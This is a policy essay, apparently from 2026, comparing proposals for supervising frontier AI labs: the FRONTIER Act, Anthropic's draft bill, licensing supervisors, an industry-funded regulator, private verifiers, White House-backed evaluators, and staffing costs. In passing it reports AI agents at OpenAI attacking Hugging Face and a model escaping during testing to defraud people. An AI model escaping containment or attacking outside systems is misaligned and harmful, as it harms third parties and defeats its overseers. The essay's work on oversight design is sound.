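Hashim thinks Anthropic's draft handles security, containment failures and automated AI research better than the FRONTIER Act does. The draft's reliance on a judge is also understandable after the government restricted Anthropic's models in June without a public explanation. But the FRONTIER Act also provides for a judge, who would hear the case after the model had stopped. Under Anthropic's draft, the model could stay in use until the department had won its case. That could be too slow, since the agents at OpenAI took only three days to get from a new message board to an attack.

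In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for governments to have the legal authority "to block or deter dangerous deployments". Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the company's draft bill put that proposal into legislative language for a few congressional offices and left out some things the company wanted, according to *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cimino has promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws. The FRONTIER Act would also override much of the California, New York and Illinois laws, so a weak federal bill could leave the public with less protection than it has now.

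OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wants to add rules on containing models because of the Hugging Face attack. The bill was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. That month, Semafor thought only a Senate bill by Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune had a chance of passing before 2027, but the text of that bill was not yet public.

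| | Enter and stay | Compel information | Delay or stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants (NRC) | Yes, at every plant | Yes | Yes |
| Large banks (the Fed) | Yes, though it now uses this less | Yes | Yes, but mostly by informal demand |
| EU AI Office | No posting; perhaps visits | Yes, mainly for models on the market | Can restrict or recall a model on the market |
| California, New York and Illinois | No | Set reports; audits in Illinois from 2028 | No |
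| CAISI and the UK institute | No | No | No |
| Independent evaluators in labs | While the lab agrees | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Private verifiers only | Yes, mostly through verifiers | Yes, in an emergency |
| Anthropic's draft (proposed) | No known provision for officials | Mostly through private evaluators | Only through a court |

### A supervisor with a licence to withhold

Peter Wills's design would supply the intermediate powers that the FRONTIER Act lacks. A company would have to accept supervision before its largest training runs, so a lab that refused supervisors access to its logs or meetings would risk losing its right to train. Supervisors would begin by collecting regular reports and spreading good practices between labs. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes to a system or, in extreme cases, revoke the company's licence. In late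 May, a supervisor with these powers could have told OpenAI to explain its agents' behaviour before running more tests, without having to show that lives were in imminent danger.

Wills accepts that so much discretion can lead to arbitrary decisions and leave companies unsure how to comply. This is a bigger problem under an administration that has already restricted one company's models by an unusual route. A lab that had criticised the president might wait longer than a competitor to have its licence renewed.

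The government can already stop models without a supervision law. A law could at least require written reasons, a deadline and a hearing, which Anthropic would have welcomed in June. This argument is persuasive for formal orders but much weaker for informal pressure, because a hint that an official is "uncomfortable" with a launch leaves nothing for a court to review. It would help to keep records of dissent and contacts, and to have licence revocations decided by a board whose members the president could not easily dismiss.

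The other difficulty is political. No bill now before Congress would require a lab to get a licence before training a model, and the president's June order on AI testing expressly created no such requirement.

### A regulator that the labs pay for

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body for frontier AI on 14 July 2026. He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. Brokerage firms fund FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. Labs would submit models to the new body for testing up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of selling them in the United States. The White House was soon reviewing a similar plan that Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, had helped develop, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in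 *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

The three of them think the form is reasonable but worry about its funding. They compare the funding to that of the credit-rating agencies, which lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis after companies that issued securities had paid for their own ratings. FINRA's board must have more public members than industry members, but critics fear that public members also develop conflicts of interest over time.

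Nguyen and colleagues would therefore have people with no industry funding define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Labs would pay for shared testing equipment, and research and civil-rights organisations would run the tests. Each lab would commit money and access, including access to internal models, together for several years so that it could not quietly withdraw either.

A regulator can take industry money and remain independent if companies cannot withhold it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers much of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates, and a plant owner that dislikes an inspection still has to pay. A body that depended on voluntary payments from about five labs would be in a much weaker position, because it could lose a fifth of its income if one of them stopped paying.

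FINRA also has more legal backing than the comparison suggests. Almost every American broker that deals with the public has to join, and FINRA can demand records and expel members. Without similar legislation, an AI version would be a group of companies testing each other's products by agreement. Hassabis's 30-day review also has the limits of any pre-release test. It would not have covered the models that attacked Hugging Face unless the body had the access to internal models that Nguyen and colleagues recommend.

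### Competing private verifiers

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, instead proposes letting labs choose to submit to a government-authorised private body. If a lab met that body's standards, people harmed by a customer's misuse of its models could not sue the lab for damages. Several bodies would compete on cost, standards and methods, and the government could authorise any number of them.

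Ball thinks a single government regulator would adapt too slowly and that courts are badly suited to setting AI safety standards. Courts usually ask whether a company could reasonably have foreseen a harm, which is hard to judge for a general intelligence that people can use for almost anything. He notes that a phone company is not liable when a fraudster uses its network. But he would not shield a lab from liability if its own model escaped during testing and defrauded people, and something close to this happened at OpenAI a year later. The bargain therefore offers a lab little reward for controlling models it never sells, although Ball wants the private bodies to oversee the whole company.

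The Institute for Law and AI objects that developers would usually choose and pay the organisation that certifies them, so a verifier with high standards could lose customers to one with lower standards. The institute would instead require developers to buy liability insurance, so that an insurer that misjudged the risk would lose its own money.

Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he wrote the paper, and the nonprofit turned his idea into model legislation. Fathom supports competition between verifiers who are accountable for what happens after they approve a model, and it says the FRONTIER Act tries to make them accountable. Verifiers could lose their licences if models they had approved proved inadequately protected, unless they had warned the company and it had ignored them. The Act would also require verifiers to show that they were independent of the industry.

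This is a partial answer because catastrophes are rare, so a lax verifier might keep its licence for ten years without anyone finding out. The bill also makes verifiers immune from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. Insurance has a similar weakness, since an insurer might collect premiums for years before a disaster that costs more than it can pay. Ball also describes how uncertainty about liability in the 1980s left makers of vaccines and aircraft struggling to get insurance.

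*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends standard terms to stop companies shopping for friendly auditors, a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, and new ways of paying auditors. With so few labs, the government could assign a verifier to each one, set the fee and change the pairing every few years. That would remove most of the competition Ball wants, but that competition has little value when there are only five customers to please.

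Some companies object to verifiers altogether. NetChoice, a technology industry group, argued that the audits proposed in the discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act could endanger trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Labs have weakened this objection by voluntarily giving METR, Apollo and others access.

### Evaluators sent by the White House

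Leicht does not expect Congress to act in time. He wants the administration to tell the labs that it expects them to admit independent evaluators, who would investigate incidents and work inside the companies permanently. If something looked wrong, a White House official would phone a chief executive and ask for the evaluators to look into it. The evaluators could phone an official if they saw an emergency. He expects labs to comply because they would fear something worse and because OpenAI and Anthropic would not risk their plans to go public.

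Leicht gives several reasons for using private evaluators. The government lacks the expertise, and nobody knows which department will end up in charge of AI. Evaluators also know the people in the labs. If officials from the National Security Agency joined a lab's Slack channel, Leicht expects that staff would stop talking there.

He objects to officials mainly on principle. China's Communist Party places political officials in private companies, and he thinks Americans are right to dislike this. Private evaluators would put a layer between the government's chain of command and some of America's most important companies.

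The Chinese comparison is weaker than it seems, however, because American inspectors already work in nuclear plants and banks without running them. The law defines what a resident inspector may demand, his agency publishes most of his findings, and the plant's owner can challenge an order. An evaluator whom the White House sent with only a phone call would face none of these limits. If she went where officials told her and answered the questions they asked, she would be doing a government inspector's job without the duties that come with it. Separating the evaluator from the government protects companies only if she can refuse an improper request.

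Leicht acknowledges most of this. He calls the arrangement objectionable, doubts that it is strictly constitutional and would prefer legislation. He defends it as a stopgap that the administration could later replace with contracts, an industry-funded regulator or a law. He argues that the danger of evaluators growing too friendly with the labs is worse now, while labs choose whether to admit them, and that evaluators with government backing would have less need to be polite.

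That seems right, as long as the government keeps supporting them. An evaluator who had offended a lab while acting on the White House's instructions would be vulnerable if the next official in the job lost interest. The stopgap's great advantage is that it could start within days, whereas the FRONTIER Act's verifiers might need 18 months.

### How many people would it take?

The New York Fed had an average of 12 dedicated staff on each of its largest firms in 2014, and as many as 21. If each frontier lab needs 15 to 20 because its systems change quickly, five labs would need 75 to 100. The Fed also used about nine specialists for each firm. At the same rate, five labs would need about 45 more experts in subjects such as biology, computer security and training methods. The total would be 120 to 145 people, not counting lawyers, managers or a team to run the regulator's own tests.

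METR had about 35 employees in September 2026, so this is roughly four times its size. CAISI's budget of $10 million a year would pay for about 40 people at $250,000 each, with nothing left for computing power. The UK institute, which had more than 100 technical staff in 2025, comes closest. The three organisations together might have enough people, but those people already have other work, and many work for another country.

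Money is not the main obstacle. If each of 145 people cost $500,000 a year, including a salary high enough to attract some of the labs' own researchers, the total would be about $73 million a year. Anthropic expects to invest an average of $200 million a year in its evaluation work with Accenture. An annual fee of less than $15 million on each of five labs could cover the whole cost.

The shortage of qualified people is harder to solve, and private verifiers would face it too. They could pay more than a government agency and hire faster, but they would recruit from the same small group. If a regulator and several verifiers hired at the same time, they would mostly take staff from each other and from METR.

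A regulator could start smaller, with a team of six at each of five labs, the size of METR's team at Anthropic, and about 20 shared specialists, for a total of 50 people. They would be too few to follow everything a lab does, but might be enough to read the list of problems every day, attend the security team's meetings and ask which tests are running without monitoring.
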